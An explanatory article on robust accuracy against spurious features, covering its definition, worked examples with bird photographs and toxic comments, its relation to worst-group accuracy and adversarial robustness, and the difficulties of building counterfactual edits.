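# Robust accuracy against a spurious feature, and what it reveals about a model's reliance on that feature

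## Spurious features and why ordinary accuracy hides them

Robust accuracy against a spurious feature is the share of test questions that a machine learning model answers correctly regardless of the value of some irrelevant property, such as the scenery behind an animal in a photograph or the group of people that a comment mentions. If robust accuracy is much lower than ordinary accuracy, many of the model's correct answers depended on the irrelevant property.

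These models are mostly classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. The category that counts as correct for an input is its label, which a person usually supplies, for example by looking at a photograph and writing "bird". Developers gather thousands of labeled examples and hold some back as a test set. A learning algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the sorting rules by adjusting the classifier's internal numbers until its answers match the labels on the remaining examples. Standard accuracy is the share of test items the classifier gets right when none of them have been altered.

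Training and test items usually come from the same source, so any quirk of the source turns up in both. If most of the cows in a photo collection stand on grass, most of the cows in its test set do too, and a classifier that responds to grass will score well.

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) divides an input into core features z, which determine the label, and a spurious feature s, which correlates with the label in the data but does not determine it. A rule that predicts the label from s is a shortcut, which *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) defines as a spurious rule that holds in the training data but fails in real-world use. A classifier relies on the shortcut if its predictions change when only s changes.

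A feature can be correlated with the label in the training data without the classifier relying on it. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on images of handwritten digits in which color and digit nearly always went together. This correlation badly hurt a classifier that had to name the digit but hardly affected one that had to name the color. Nobody can therefore tell from the training data alone whether a classifier relies on a spurious feature; someone has to test the classifier.

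### A comment and a photograph

Many websites use classifiers to flag toxic comments, roughly those rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes work on one such classifier at Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Its training data were 127,820 comments from Wikipedia editors' discussion pages, and human raters had marked each as toxic or not. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences like "I am a gay man".

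*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) gives a starker pair of examples. Its baseline classifier assigned a 98% probability of being toxic to "Some people are gay" and 2% to "Some people are straight". The sentences differ in one word, and neither is rude. The identity term is the spurious feature, and the core features are in the rest of the comment.

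The word counts make the classifier's behavior easy to understand. Dixon and colleagues found "gay" in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall, so a comment containing the word was six times as likely to be toxic as the average comment. Toxic comments made up 9.6% of a test set from the same data. If that share holds throughout the data, more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. The word was therefore a good predictor of toxicity in that collection, even though it does not make a comment toxic.

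*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) separated the objects in a large set of pictures from their backgrounds, recombined them, and tested ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on the results. In one example, the model correctly labeled a photograph of an insect, but it also labeled the background "insect" when the insect was removed. It was wrong when the same insect appeared on plain black or against a background from a different category of picture. It still classified the insect correctly after two other changes of background, so a classifier need not rely entirely on the background. It can use the object and its surroundings together, and which of them decides the answer may vary from one picture to the next.

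These two cases raise somewhat different concerns. A Stanford AI Lab summary of the research treats the comment as a fairness problem, because a sentence about Muslims should get the same score as an otherwise identical one about Christians. It treats the photograph as a robustness problem, because an object recognizer should still work when the object appears in a new setting.

### Groups, and what an average conceals

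Sorting the test items into groups helps show how such behavior escapes a test. A group consists of all the items that share both a label and a value of the spurious feature. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The label is "waterbird" or "landbird", and the spurious feature is the background, which is water or land. Waterbirds appear mostly on water and landbirds mostly on land. The two labels and two backgrounds give four groups.

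Nam and colleagues supply names for the two kinds of group. An item is aligned if a rule that used the spurious feature alone would get it right, and conflicting if that rule would get it wrong. For 1,000 invented test photographs, the groups might look like this:

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Label "waterbird" | aligned, 450 photographs | conflicting, 50 photographs |
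| Label "landbird" | conflicting, 50 photographs | aligned, 450 photographs |

A classifier that answers "waterbird" whenever there is water in the picture and "landbird" otherwise gets all 900 aligned photographs right and all 100 conflicting ones wrong. Its standard accuracy is 90%, although it does not use any information about the bird itself.

A classifier could instead use only the bird and misclassify one photograph in ten, regardless of the background. It would get 405 right in each large group and 45 in each small one, or 900 in total, which gives it the same standard accuracy as the background classifier.

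When someone swaps the backgrounds, the bird classifier gives the same 1,000 answers as before, but the background classifier changes every answer, so it gets no photograph right on both backgrounds. Robust accuracy, which counts a photograph only if the answer is correct on both, is 90% for the bird classifier and zero for the background classifier.

The accuracy of a rule that uses only the spurious feature equals the share of aligned examples in the test set, so a stronger correlation makes reliance on that feature harder to detect. In one version of the colored digits, 99.5% of the training images were aligned, and a rule using only color would score 99.5% on a test set with the same mixture. Nam and colleagues instead tested an ordinarily trained classifier on a set where color and digit were unrelated, and it got 35.34% right. The gap is smaller on Waterbirds but still large. Sagawa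 and colleagues report that a standard classifier scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs showed a waterbird on land.

In all of these cases, average accuracy is a sound forecast as long as new items arrive in the same proportions as before, but it gives little weight to small groups. The toxic-comment example is an extreme case. On the frequencies above, harmless comments containing the word "gay" make up only about 0.2% of all comments, so a classifier could misjudge every one of them and lose only about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

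Dixon and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried to correct their classifier. They added 4,620 presumably harmless passages from Wikipedia articles so that the over-represented identity terms would also appear in harmless text. They scored the original and corrected classifiers by AUC, the chance that a randomly picked toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly picked harmless one. On a test set of short template sentences filled in with identity terms, the AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960. On the general test set, it fell from 0.960 to 0.959. Anyone choosing between the two classifiers by their general test scores would have kept the original, biased one.

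### "Spurious" is a judgment about the task

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows why no statistic will pick out the spurious features. Suppose that restaurant reviewers happen to like pizza. Then "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive reviews, and the correlations give no reason to treat the two words differently. But a reader of English knows that changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" keeps the review positive, while changing it to "the pizza was greasy" does not.

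A word can also affect the label without correlating with it. Eisenstein constructs a small artificial language in which one can balance the sentences so that neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" correlates with a review's sentiment. Yet adding "wasn't", or replacing "delicious" with "disappointing", still turns a good review into a bad one. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the domain.

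Formal definitions tend to rely on this knowledge without stating it. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. That can't be literally true of the training data, where the attribute causes trouble because it predicts the label rather well. The definition makes sense only if "non-predictive" refers to the task the data collectors had in mind.

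What researchers do have in mind varies. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, went through 287 papers. In statistics a spurious correlation is one without a causal link between the two things, but only 12 of the papers, or 4%, used a causal definition. The commonest complaint, in 44% of the papers, was that the correlation would not hold in new data. In 36% it was irrelevance to the task, in 28% harm, and in 18% that a human would not go about the task that way. (A paper could make more than one of these complaints.)

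A feature can be spurious on one of these grounds but not on another. Online abuse does single out minorities, so mentions of these groups are a stable sign of toxicity, as Bell and Wang point out. An identity term is therefore a good feature by the test of new data. The objection is that using it does harm, because the classifier penalizes people who mention the group innocently.

Another of their examples is a photograph of an angler holding up a fish, from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures. The photograph is labeled "tench", the species of the fish. ImageNet's thousand categories include "scuba diver" but not "angler", so the person counts as irrelevant. If the label were "angler", the person would be the core of the image, and we might well worry that the classifier was relying on the fish.

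Once people have decided that the background is irrelevant to what kind of bird is shown, whether a classifier's answers change with the background is a question of fact, so the measurement is not arbitrary. But robust accuracy is always measured against a feature that someone has identified, and the same classifier may rely on another that hasn't been considered.

### Where the term comes from

Researchers first used the term "robust accuracy" for a different problem, adversarial examples. In the 2010s, they discovered that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a classifier give a confident wrong answer. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) contrasts "standard accuracy" with "adversarially robust accuracy", which is the model's accuracy when an adversary can make the most damaging change to each input within a small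 fixed limit.

In a theoretical example from Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier's robustness depends on which features it uses. One feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and the adversary cannot reverse it. Many other features are each only weakly correlated with the label. A classifier that combines these weak features can be right almost always, but the adversary can reverse its prediction by changing each of them slightly. They proved that any classifier in this setting with at least 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

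Khani and Liang adopted the term in a December 2020 paper, which they presented the following year at FAccT, the ACM's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Their definition still uses the worst case, but instead of allowing tiny alterations anywhere in the input, it changes only one named spurious feature, which may take any of its possible values. They describe this definition as common in work on perturbed inputs. They also note that it is close to counterfactual ideas of fairness, which compare how a model treats a person with how it would have treated the same person if a sensitive attribute such as nationality had been different.

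Papers still use the term "robust accuracy" differently. Sagawa and colleagues at one point write "robust accuracies" for the accuracy in the worst group, which is measured without changing any photograph. Two papers that report robust accuracy on the same bird photographs may therefore have measured different things.

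## How robust accuracy is defined and computed

Khani and Liang consider a model M that takes two inputs, the core features z and the spurious feature s, and returns a prediction M(z, s). A loss function compares the prediction with the label y and gives a number, which is larger the worse the prediction is. The standard error is the average loss on test items as they come:

Error(M) = E[loss(y, M(z, s))]

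E stands for the average over test items. The robust error keeps each item's core features and label but lets the spurious feature vary:

RobustError(M) = E[max over s′ in S of loss(y, M(z, s′))]

S is the set of values the feature can take, and s′ is any one of them. For each item, we compute the loss for every s′ in S and keep the largest. We then average these losses over all items. Because we take the maximum separately for each item, the worst background can be water for one photograph and land for another.

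The classifier described earlier gave "Some people are straight" a 2% probability of being toxic and "Some people are gay" 98%. If the loss is the squared difference between this probability and the correct answer, which is 0 for a harmless comment, then the first comment has a loss of 0.0004 as written and 0.9604 when "gay" replaces "straight". It therefore adds almost nothing to the standard error but a lot to the robust error.

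Accuracy uses a cruder loss, 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The largest number in a list of zeros and ones is 1 if the list contains even a single 1, so an item counts toward the robust error if the model gets it wrong under any value of the feature. Robust accuracy is one minus this error:

Robust accuracy = share of test items for which M(z, s′) = y for every s′ in S

Scoring each prediction as right or wrong ignores how much the model's score changes with the spurious feature. With a cutoff at 50%, a harmless comment passes if its toxicity score moves between 2% and 48% depending on the identity term, but fails if the score moves between 49% and 51%. An advantage is that robust accuracy always lies between 0 and 100%, while squared error has no upper limit. Khani and Liang point out that the robust error in their linear models can be infinite if s can take any value, so they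 confine s to an interval.

As long as S includes the value each item actually has, robust accuracy can't be higher than standard accuracy. The two are equal if none of the model's correct answers depends on the feature, which Khani and Liang call the ideal case. Their core model always meets this condition because it never receives the feature.

### The calculation, with ten photographs

With a short list of values, the calculation takes five steps:

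1. List the values in S, for example "water" and "land".
2. For each test item, make one copy per value, changing only the spurious feature. (It isn't always obvious which edits do that.)
3. Run the model on every copy and compare its answer with the item's original label. Mark a right answer 1 and a wrong one 0.
4. For each item, keep the lowest mark.
5. Average these lowest marks over all the items.

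The number of predictions needed is the number of test items times the number of values the spurious feature can take. In one of Khani and Liang's experiments, the model predicts whether a celebrity in a photograph is wearing lipstick, and the spurious feature is whether the person is wearing earrings. With two values and 10,000 test photographs, that takes 20,000 predictions. Another experiment uses a digit from 0 to 9 as the spurious feature, so the same number of test items takes 100,000. Moving on to the next item as soon as the model gives a wrong answer avoids some of these predictions.

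Suppose a bird classifier produces these results on ten photographs:

| Number of photographs | Original background | Other background | Lowest mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | right | right | 1 |
| 3 | right | wrong | 0 |
| 1 | wrong | right | 0 |
| 1 | wrong | wrong | 0 |

The classifier gets eight of the ten photographs right on their original backgrounds, so its standard accuracy is 80%. It gets only five right on both backgrounds, so its robust accuracy is 50%. The three photographs in the second row account for the gap of 30 percentage points.

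A simpler test would be to swap all ten backgrounds and measure accuracy again. The classifier would then get six photographs right, the five in the first row and the one in the third. Its accuracy would fall by only 20 points, because the photograph that the swap corrects offsets one of the three that it causes the classifier to get wrong. Picking a background at random for each photograph would give 70% accuracy on average, which understates the effect of the background even more.

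Adding a value to S can lower robust accuracy but never raise it, because the model must then get one more copy of each item right. If a model is right on 90% of copies and its errors are independent across copies of an item, its robust accuracy would be 81% with two values, 35% with ten and 17% with seventeen. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a hard item tends to be hard in every version. Even so, a robust accuracy against earrings is not directly comparable with one against a long list of identity terms.

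### The worst test set that reassignment can produce

Robust accuracy is also the lowest accuracy the model can get on the test set when someone chooses the spurious feature's value separately for each item and leaves the core features and labels unchanged.

To prove this, number the items from 1 to n. Let c(i, v) be 1 if the model is right on item i when the feature has value v, and 0 otherwise. A reassignment r gives item i the feature value r(i), so accuracy on the rebuilt test set is the average of c(i, r(i)) over all n items.

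Whatever value the reassignment r gives item i, the mark c(i, r(i)) is at least as high as the item's lowest mark. Accuracy under r is the average of these marks, so it cannot be lower than the average of the lowest marks, which is the robust accuracy.

It remains to show that some reassignment lowers accuracy to the average of the items' lowest marks. We can give each item a value that produces its lowest mark, because the choice for one item doesn't restrict the choice for any other. Accuracy on the resulting test set is that average, so the two quantities are equal.

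For the ten photographs, the worst reassignment swaps the backgrounds of the three in the second row and leaves the other seven unchanged. There are 1,024 ways of assigning two backgrounds to ten photographs, but 20 predictions are enough to find the worst assignment.

Robust accuracy can therefore serve as a guarantee. If a future test set contains the same birds in the same poses and only the backgrounds change, the classifier will get at least 50% right, however the new backgrounds correlate with the birds. The guarantee doesn't cover different birds or blurrier photographs.

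As a forecast, however, robust accuracy may well be too pessimistic. The worst reassignment places the backgrounds to cause this particular classifier the most errors, and an ordinary change in the data is very unlikely to do the same. Accuracy falls less when the reassignment is restricted. Swapping either all ten backgrounds or none can lower it only to 60%, and swapping at most one can lower it only to 70%.

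The same argument appears in the theory of adversarial examples. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (Tu, Zhang and Tao, 2018) shows that a model's adversarial error on the original data equals its ordinary error after every item is moved to the worst point in its permitted neighborhood. The paper also notes that the moved data depend on the model. Two classifiers with a robust accuracy of 50% may therefore have been scored on quite different test sets.

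*Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves the equality in the form of a worst case over a family of distributions called an ∞-Wasserstein ball, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives a more general version. Roughly, the ball contains every distribution reachable by moving each item no farther than a fixed distance. The limit has to apply to each item separately. If it applied only to the average distance, a few items could move very far while the rest stayed in place, and the worst case could be worse than the one calculated item by item.

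### Worst-group accuracy is a different measure

Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, also report "robust accuracy", but they mean something else by it. They illustrate it with points on a plane that belong to two classes. A point's horizontal position is the feature a classifier ought to use, and its vertical position is a spurious feature that usually agrees with the class. This makes four subclasses, two of them small, and robust accuracy is the accuracy in the worst of the four. In the vocabulary of Sagawa and colleagues, that is worst-group accuracy:

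Worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (share of items in g that the model gets right)

*The Clever Hans Mirage* describes robust accuracy as the most common measure of robustness to spurious correlations. Computing it requires only a record of which group each test item belongs to.

Robust accuracy and worst-group accuracy both use a minimum and an average, but in opposite orders. For robust accuracy, we take the minimum over the versions of each item and then average over items. For worst-group accuracy, we average over the items in each group and then take the minimum over groups.

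Worst-group accuracy is also the lowest accuracy a model can have on any test set made by mixing the groups in new proportions. Accuracy on a mixture is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them, and a test set drawn entirely from the worst group reaches that level. The number of waterbirds on land can vary between these test sets, but the photographs are not altered. Sagawa and colleagues chose this family of test sets for its realism, because training against a broader one can optimize models for implausible worst cases.

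A model can have no gap between its standard and robust accuracy and still have low worst-group accuracy. Suppose that half of the 1,000 invented photographs from before show waterbirds, and that waterbirds are harder to recognize than landbirds. A classifier that ignores the background gets 95% of landbirds and 70% of waterbirds right on either background. Its standard and robust accuracy are both 82.5%, so the gap is zero, but its worst-group accuracy is only 70%.

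*The Clever Hans Mirage* claims that worst-group accuracy will be high if a model doesn't exploit spurious attributes. That holds only if the groups are about equally difficult. Khani and Liang's core model for detecting lipstick is a counterexample. It can't use the earrings feature, so its gap is zero, but its accuracy ranges from 59.1% in one group to 85.2% in another.

Conversely, a classifier can rely on the background even when its accuracy is the same in every group. Suppose that in each of the four groups, a second classifier gets 60% of the photographs right on both backgrounds, 20% right only on the original background and 20% right only on the other one. Its accuracy is then 80% in every group, but its robust accuracy is 60%, and a quarter of its correct answers depended on the background. Comparing groups reveals reliance only if it favors some groups over others, and this classifier's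 reliance differs from picture to picture and cancels out within each group.

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found evidence that the first problem affects widely used tests. They trained each model twice, once in the ordinary way and once giving more weight to items from small groups, which penalizes use of the spurious correlation. Their statistic, K, compares how well the two versions predict the labels in the worst group. It is well above zero if the second version does much better, which suggests that the correlation makes the group hard.

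K was 1.32 for Waterbirds, −0.15 for MultiNLI and −0.47 for NICO++, an image collection. MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs in which negation words like "never" are a spurious sign that the sentences contradict each other. Accuracy varied between groups almost as much in MultiNLI and NICO++ (standard deviations of about 11 points) as in Waterbirds (12.65 points). Something other than the spurious correlation therefore probably accounts for most of the weak groups in MultiNLI and NICO++. K depends on the model and on how well the reweighting works, so it isn't proof, but a low worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI is poor evidence that a model relies on negation words.

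Worst-group accuracy also depends on how the groups are defined. Sagawa and colleagues divided MultiNLI into six groups, while Zhou and colleagues split the negation words into two sets and got nine. Splitting a group can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, because at least one part must have accuracy no higher than that of the whole group. Very small groups also make the minimum unreliable. In a test on abusive tweets, Zhou and colleagues started with 16 groups and merged all those with fewer than 100 test items. Robust accuracy over edited copies avoids this problem because every item counts equally, regardless of its group.

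Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025) use both kinds of evidence in *Invariance Pair Guidance*. They judge most of their finished classifiers by worst-group accuracy, and during training they track how often the model predicts different classes for two images that differ only in the spurious attribute.

### Checking every value, or searching for a bad one

Robust accuracy against small pixel changes, the original sense of the term, is much harder to compute. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) tests networks on small color images of 3,072 numbers each. A change may move every number up or down by at most 8/255 of its range. One standard network classified 94.78% of the unaltered images correctly and had a robust accuracy of 0%.

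The permitted changes form a continuous range, so nobody can try them all. Even if we allow only whole steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, each number has up to 17 possible values, which makes about 10^3,780 versions of a single image. Researchers instead run attacks, which are algorithms that search for a change that fools the model. A successful attack shows that the model is not robust on that image. If an attack fails, a better one might still succeed, so the measured accuracy is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

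The upper bound that an attack gives on robust accuracy can be far too high. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks and ran them on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. They got a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the reduction was more than 10%.

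They also showed that an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. A popular attack follows the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the image raises the loss fastest. If a model is extremely confident, the gradient can be so close to zero that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein divided one such model's internal scores by a constant, which changed none of its classifications, and the same attack then gave a lower and much more accurate estimate of robust accuracy.

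Even a finite set of changes can produce too many versions to test one by one. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let every word in a film review change to one of a few similar words. The choices multiply across words, so the median review has 10^31 versions. According to *Robust Encodings* (2020), the four words "the movie was miserable" have 431,842,320 misspelled versions, even with at most one typing error per word.

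Jia and colleagues therefore used certification, which gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas attacks give an upper bound. For each internal number in the model, they computed a range wide enough to cover every permitted version of the review. If even the worst end of the final range gives the right answer, the model is certain to be right on every version. The ranges may be wider than necessary, so a review can fail this check even though the model would get every version right. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) reports that a check of this kind takes only two runs of the model per item, while trying every version takes several orders of magnitude more.

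When there is a single spurious feature with only a few possible values, the tester can try every value without any of these methods. With two backgrounds, this takes two predictions per photograph and gives the exact minimum. The model doesn't need usable gradients, because the tester uses only its predictions.

The advantage shrinks when several features vary together. If earrings, a necklace and hair color each have two values, a photograph has eight versions, which is still few enough to test easily. A comment with three identity terms, each of which could be any of 17, has 4,913 versions.

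Even an exhaustive check gives an exact result only for the items and values tested. With 10,000 test items and a robust accuracy near 50%, the choice of items alone gives a standard error of about half a percentage point. The choice of values can matter more. "Water" could mean a pond, a harbor or the open sea, and a tester who tries one picture of each may miss a picture that would have caused an error. The measured robust accuracy is then an upper bound, as it is after a failed attack.

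## Which changes to the feature are allowed

The formula for robust accuracy treats the core features z and the spurious feature s as separate inputs, so we can replace s with s′ without changing z. In a photograph or a comment, the two aren't separated this way. The tester has to choose the set S of permitted values and an edit that produces each one, and both choices affect the result.

Researchers call the edited copy a counterfactual edit. It should meet three conditions:

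1. The correct label stays the same. Otherwise the tester may mark the model wrong for giving the right answer.
2. Everything else in the input stays the same. Otherwise the model may be reacting to some other change.
3. The edited input is one that the model could plausibly meet in use. Otherwise an error on it says little about how the model will behave.

### Switches, words and whole photographs

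The easiest feature to change is one that the model receives as a separate input. Khani and Liang's lipstick classifier takes a photograph and a yes-or-no entry for whether the person is wearing earrings. Changing the entry leaves every pixel of the photograph unchanged and can't affect whether the person is wearing lipstick. The changed input may be implausible, however, because the photograph may show earrings when the entry is "no". The test also measures only the classifier's reliance on the entry, so it won't detect any reliance on earrings visible in the photograph.

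Swapping a word is nearly as easy, and so is reordering the options of a multiple-choice question. But swapping a word without regard to its meaning can produce nonsense. For example, "straight" is an identity term in "Some people are straight" but not in "go straight home", so replacing it there makes no sense. Some swaps also require changing several words at once. Garg and colleagues point out that the counterpart of "Christians go to church" is "Jews go to temple". They measured the effect of swaps only on comments of about ten words or fewer, where a swap is more likely to make sense.

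Other features are spread across the whole input and are much harder to change. To test classifiers that detect blond hair or a smile, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, used an image generator to change the apparent sex of people in photographs. The photographs came from two collections of faces, CelebA and LFW. Five people judged each pair of original and edited photographs, and the researchers kept a pair if at least three judges called it correct. They kept only 230 of the 720 CelebA pairs and 144 of the 632 LFW pairs.

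The generator tended to remove make-up when it altered feminine features. Make-up isn't a sex characteristic, but Jung and colleagues allowed it to change to avoid losing pairs for that reason alone. A classifier that reacts to make-up may therefore appear to react to sex.

By Jung and colleagues' definition, the edits should leave hair length unchanged, because having a beard doesn't cause a person to have short hair. This limits what the edits can reveal. With one training method, the classifier changed its answer on 2.53% of CelebA pairs, down from 10.26%. Yet among people with the same hair-color label, the largest difference between the sexes in how often the classifier gave a particular answer rose from 47.10 to 51.01 percentage points. Jung and colleagues attribute such results to features like hair length, which correlate with sex in the photographs but which the edits don't change.

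The tester decides whether hair length belongs to the feature, and similar decisions arise with text. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, consider turning American English into British English. "Colors" clearly becomes "colours", but it is less clear whether "congress" should become "parliament". That depends on whether the locale is supposed to affect a text's topic as well as its spelling. They also note that even a fluent writer would struggle to turn a book review into a restaurant review while keeping everything else constant.

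Language models can now write such edits cheaply, but they often change more than the instructions ask for. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* with a reward model, a program developers use to score the quality of text when training language models. Their feature was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should have no effect on the score. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, affecting 30% of the words in one version, and left the other reviews unchanged. Then they instructed GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to change only the opening.

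When GPT-4o rewrote one review so that it no longer started with a vowel, it also corrected the spelling, and the review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. A tester comparing only these two versions would conclude that the reward model penalizes an opening vowel. Reber and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to start with a vowel again, and this third version also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites removed the false effect because both had clean spelling.

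Rewriting twice gives a correct average effect if the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and don't interact with the feature. It helps less with robust accuracy, which scores each item by the model's worst result on any version. A consistent change such as corrected spelling affects both versions, but a random rewriting error in either one can still make the model fail the item.

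### When the swap changes the right answer

An edit that changes only the feature can still change the correct label. Garg and colleagues give the pair "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". People on internet forums often use "gay" as an insult but rarely use "straight" as one, so only the sentence with "gay" is likely to be toxic. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and exclude them from the permitted edits, so the set S varies from comment to comment.

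Excluding these pairs requires a way to recognize them. Garg and colleagues mostly restrict their analysis to comments that human raters marked as harmless, since these should stay harmless under most swaps. A comment that is toxic only because it attacks a particular vulnerable group will usually become harmless when it names a different group. Some swaps also make a harmless comment toxic, as when a comment about "black power" becomes one about "white power".

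Swapping identity terms changed an ordinary classifier's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by an average of 0.241 on toxic comments and 0.140 on harmless ones. Some of the extra change on toxic comments may well be correct behavior.

Their results also show that training a classifier to ignore identity terms everywhere can cause errors. One such classifier misjudged 83 toxic comments that the ordinary classifier had got right. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had asymmetric counterfactuals. The new classifier also corrected 20 of the ordinary classifier's errors, and none of those comments had asymmetric counterfactuals.

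*Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (2020) automates the exclusion with GPT-2, an early language model that can estimate how probable a sentence is. An edit counts only if the new sentence is at least as probable as the original. The reasoning is that a stereotype fits the name of one group better than others, so a swap that makes the sentence less probable may have changed its meaning. But a sentence can also become less probable just because the new term is rarer, so this filter probably discards some edits that preserve the meaning.

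Khani and Liang found asymmetric pairs in their own data, where some comments can be toxic with certain identity terms and not with others. Their toxicity classifier had a standard accuracy of 90.1% and a robust accuracy of 74.9% when the identity term could be swapped for any of 17 permitted terms. The 15.2-point gap may therefore include cases in which the classifier was right to change its answer.

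### Features that ought to matter

Changing an identity term rarely changes the correct label, but with some other features we should expect the label to change. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compares the name of a director with the word "not". A review that calls Spielberg's new film brilliant is still positive if it names a different director. But a sentence saying that a sum of money grows over time contradicts one saying that it "will not grow", and removing "not" removes the contradiction.

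Joshi and colleagues describe the difference with two probabilities. Let x be a value of the feature X, let y be a label, and let Y(X = x) be the correct label an item would have if we set X to x. Leaving out the rest of the text, which they average over, the definitions are:

Probability of necessity = P(Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y, given that X = x and Y = y)

Probability of sufficiency = P(Y(X = x) = y, given that X ≠ x and Y ≠ y)

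Necessity is the chance that replacing the feature removes the label, and sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature produces it. Both are low for a director's name. For "not", necessity is high but sufficiency is low, because the word often affects whether two sentences contradict each other but doesn't determine it alone. Joshi and colleagues call both features spurious, since neither is sufficient for the label.

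Robust accuracy is suitable only when the feature's necessity is low. It is what Feder and colleagues call an invariance test, which changes something irrelevant and checks that the answer stays the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should reverse the label and checks that the answer changes. A model that understands negation should change its answer when "not" is removed, but an invariance test would count that change as a failure.

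A model that relies too heavily on negation predicts a contradiction whenever "not" appears, regardless of the other words. To detect this fault, testers have to keep "not" and change the rest of the sentence, which can introduce new difficulties. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with another necessary feature, the overlap in wording between two sentences. Models often conclude that one sentence follows from another because the two share most of their words.

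RoBERTa-large, a language model, was trained on MultiNLI and tested on sentence pairs with high word overlap in which the second sentence did not follow from the first. It got 93.6% of the pairs from MultiNLI right but only 56.2% of those from HANS, a test set designed to expose reliance on word overlap. BERT-base, a smaller model, scored 82.5% on the MultiNLI pairs and 12.9% on HANS. HANS also requires models to understand passive sentences and words like "probably" in constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, so the low scores can't be attributed to word overlap alone.

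The data can't show which features are safe to swap, as Eisenstein's artificial language of restaurant reviews demonstrates. Half of the reviews are about pizza and half about sushi, and a number α sets how strongly the reviewers prefer pizza. The share of positive reviews is (1 + α)/2 for pizza and (1 − α)/2 for sushi. With α = 0.8, these shares are 90% and 10%, so the food is an excellent predictor of sentiment, even though replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes whether a review is positive.

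In the balanced version of the language, half of the positive reviews say "was delicious" and half "wasn't disappointing", while half of the negative ones say "was disappointing" and half "wasn't delicious". "Wasn't" is then equally common in both kinds, although adding or removing it always reverses the sentiment. Correlation and invariance can therefore occur in any combination:

| | Swapping the feature leaves the label unchanged | Swapping the feature can change the label |
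|---|---|---|
| Correlated with the label | the food, when reviewers prefer pizza | "not" in MultiNLI |
| Not correlated with the label | the food, when reviewers like both equally | "wasn't" in the balanced reviews |

Robust accuracy makes sense for the features in the left-hand column. It is most useful for those that are also correlated with the label, because the model can use them as a shortcut.

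### Values that could occur

Feder and colleagues describe positivity, the assumption in causal inference that every item has some chance of taking each value of the feature. Text often violates this assumption. For example, if a forum post contains phrases that almost reveal the author's gender, it is hard to imagine changing the gender on the author's profile while keeping the post the same.

Photographs have the same problem. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a baseline editing program pasted facial hair onto women and left visible artifacts. Cutting and pasting backgrounds can leave similar artifacts. A classifier may fail on such a picture because of the artifacts, even if it doesn't rely on the feature.

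The paper's method suppresses edits that contradict the correlations in its training data. This avoids the artifacts, but it would be a poor rule for measuring reliance. Items in the conflicting groups, such as waterbirds on land, go against the correlation, so a program that produced only common combinations might never create them. An edited input should be one that the model could encounter in use, even if it is rare in the training data.

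If the feature is a number, the tester also has to set limits on it. Suppose a toxicity classifier receives a comment and the number of comments its author has posted that day, s. It calculates a score of c + 0.01s, where c depends only on the text, and labels the comment toxic if the score is above zero. The classifier labels a harmless comment with c = −3 correctly until s exceeds 300.

If s has no upper limit, the classifier gets every harmless comment wrong at some value of s, so its robust accuracy on harmless comments is zero. It would also be zero if the weight on s were 0.000001 instead of 0.01. We could therefore tell from robust accuracy that the classifier uses the feature, but not whether this ever matters. If s can only range from 0 to 50, the classifier fails on harmless comments with c between −0.5 and 0 and gets the rest right.

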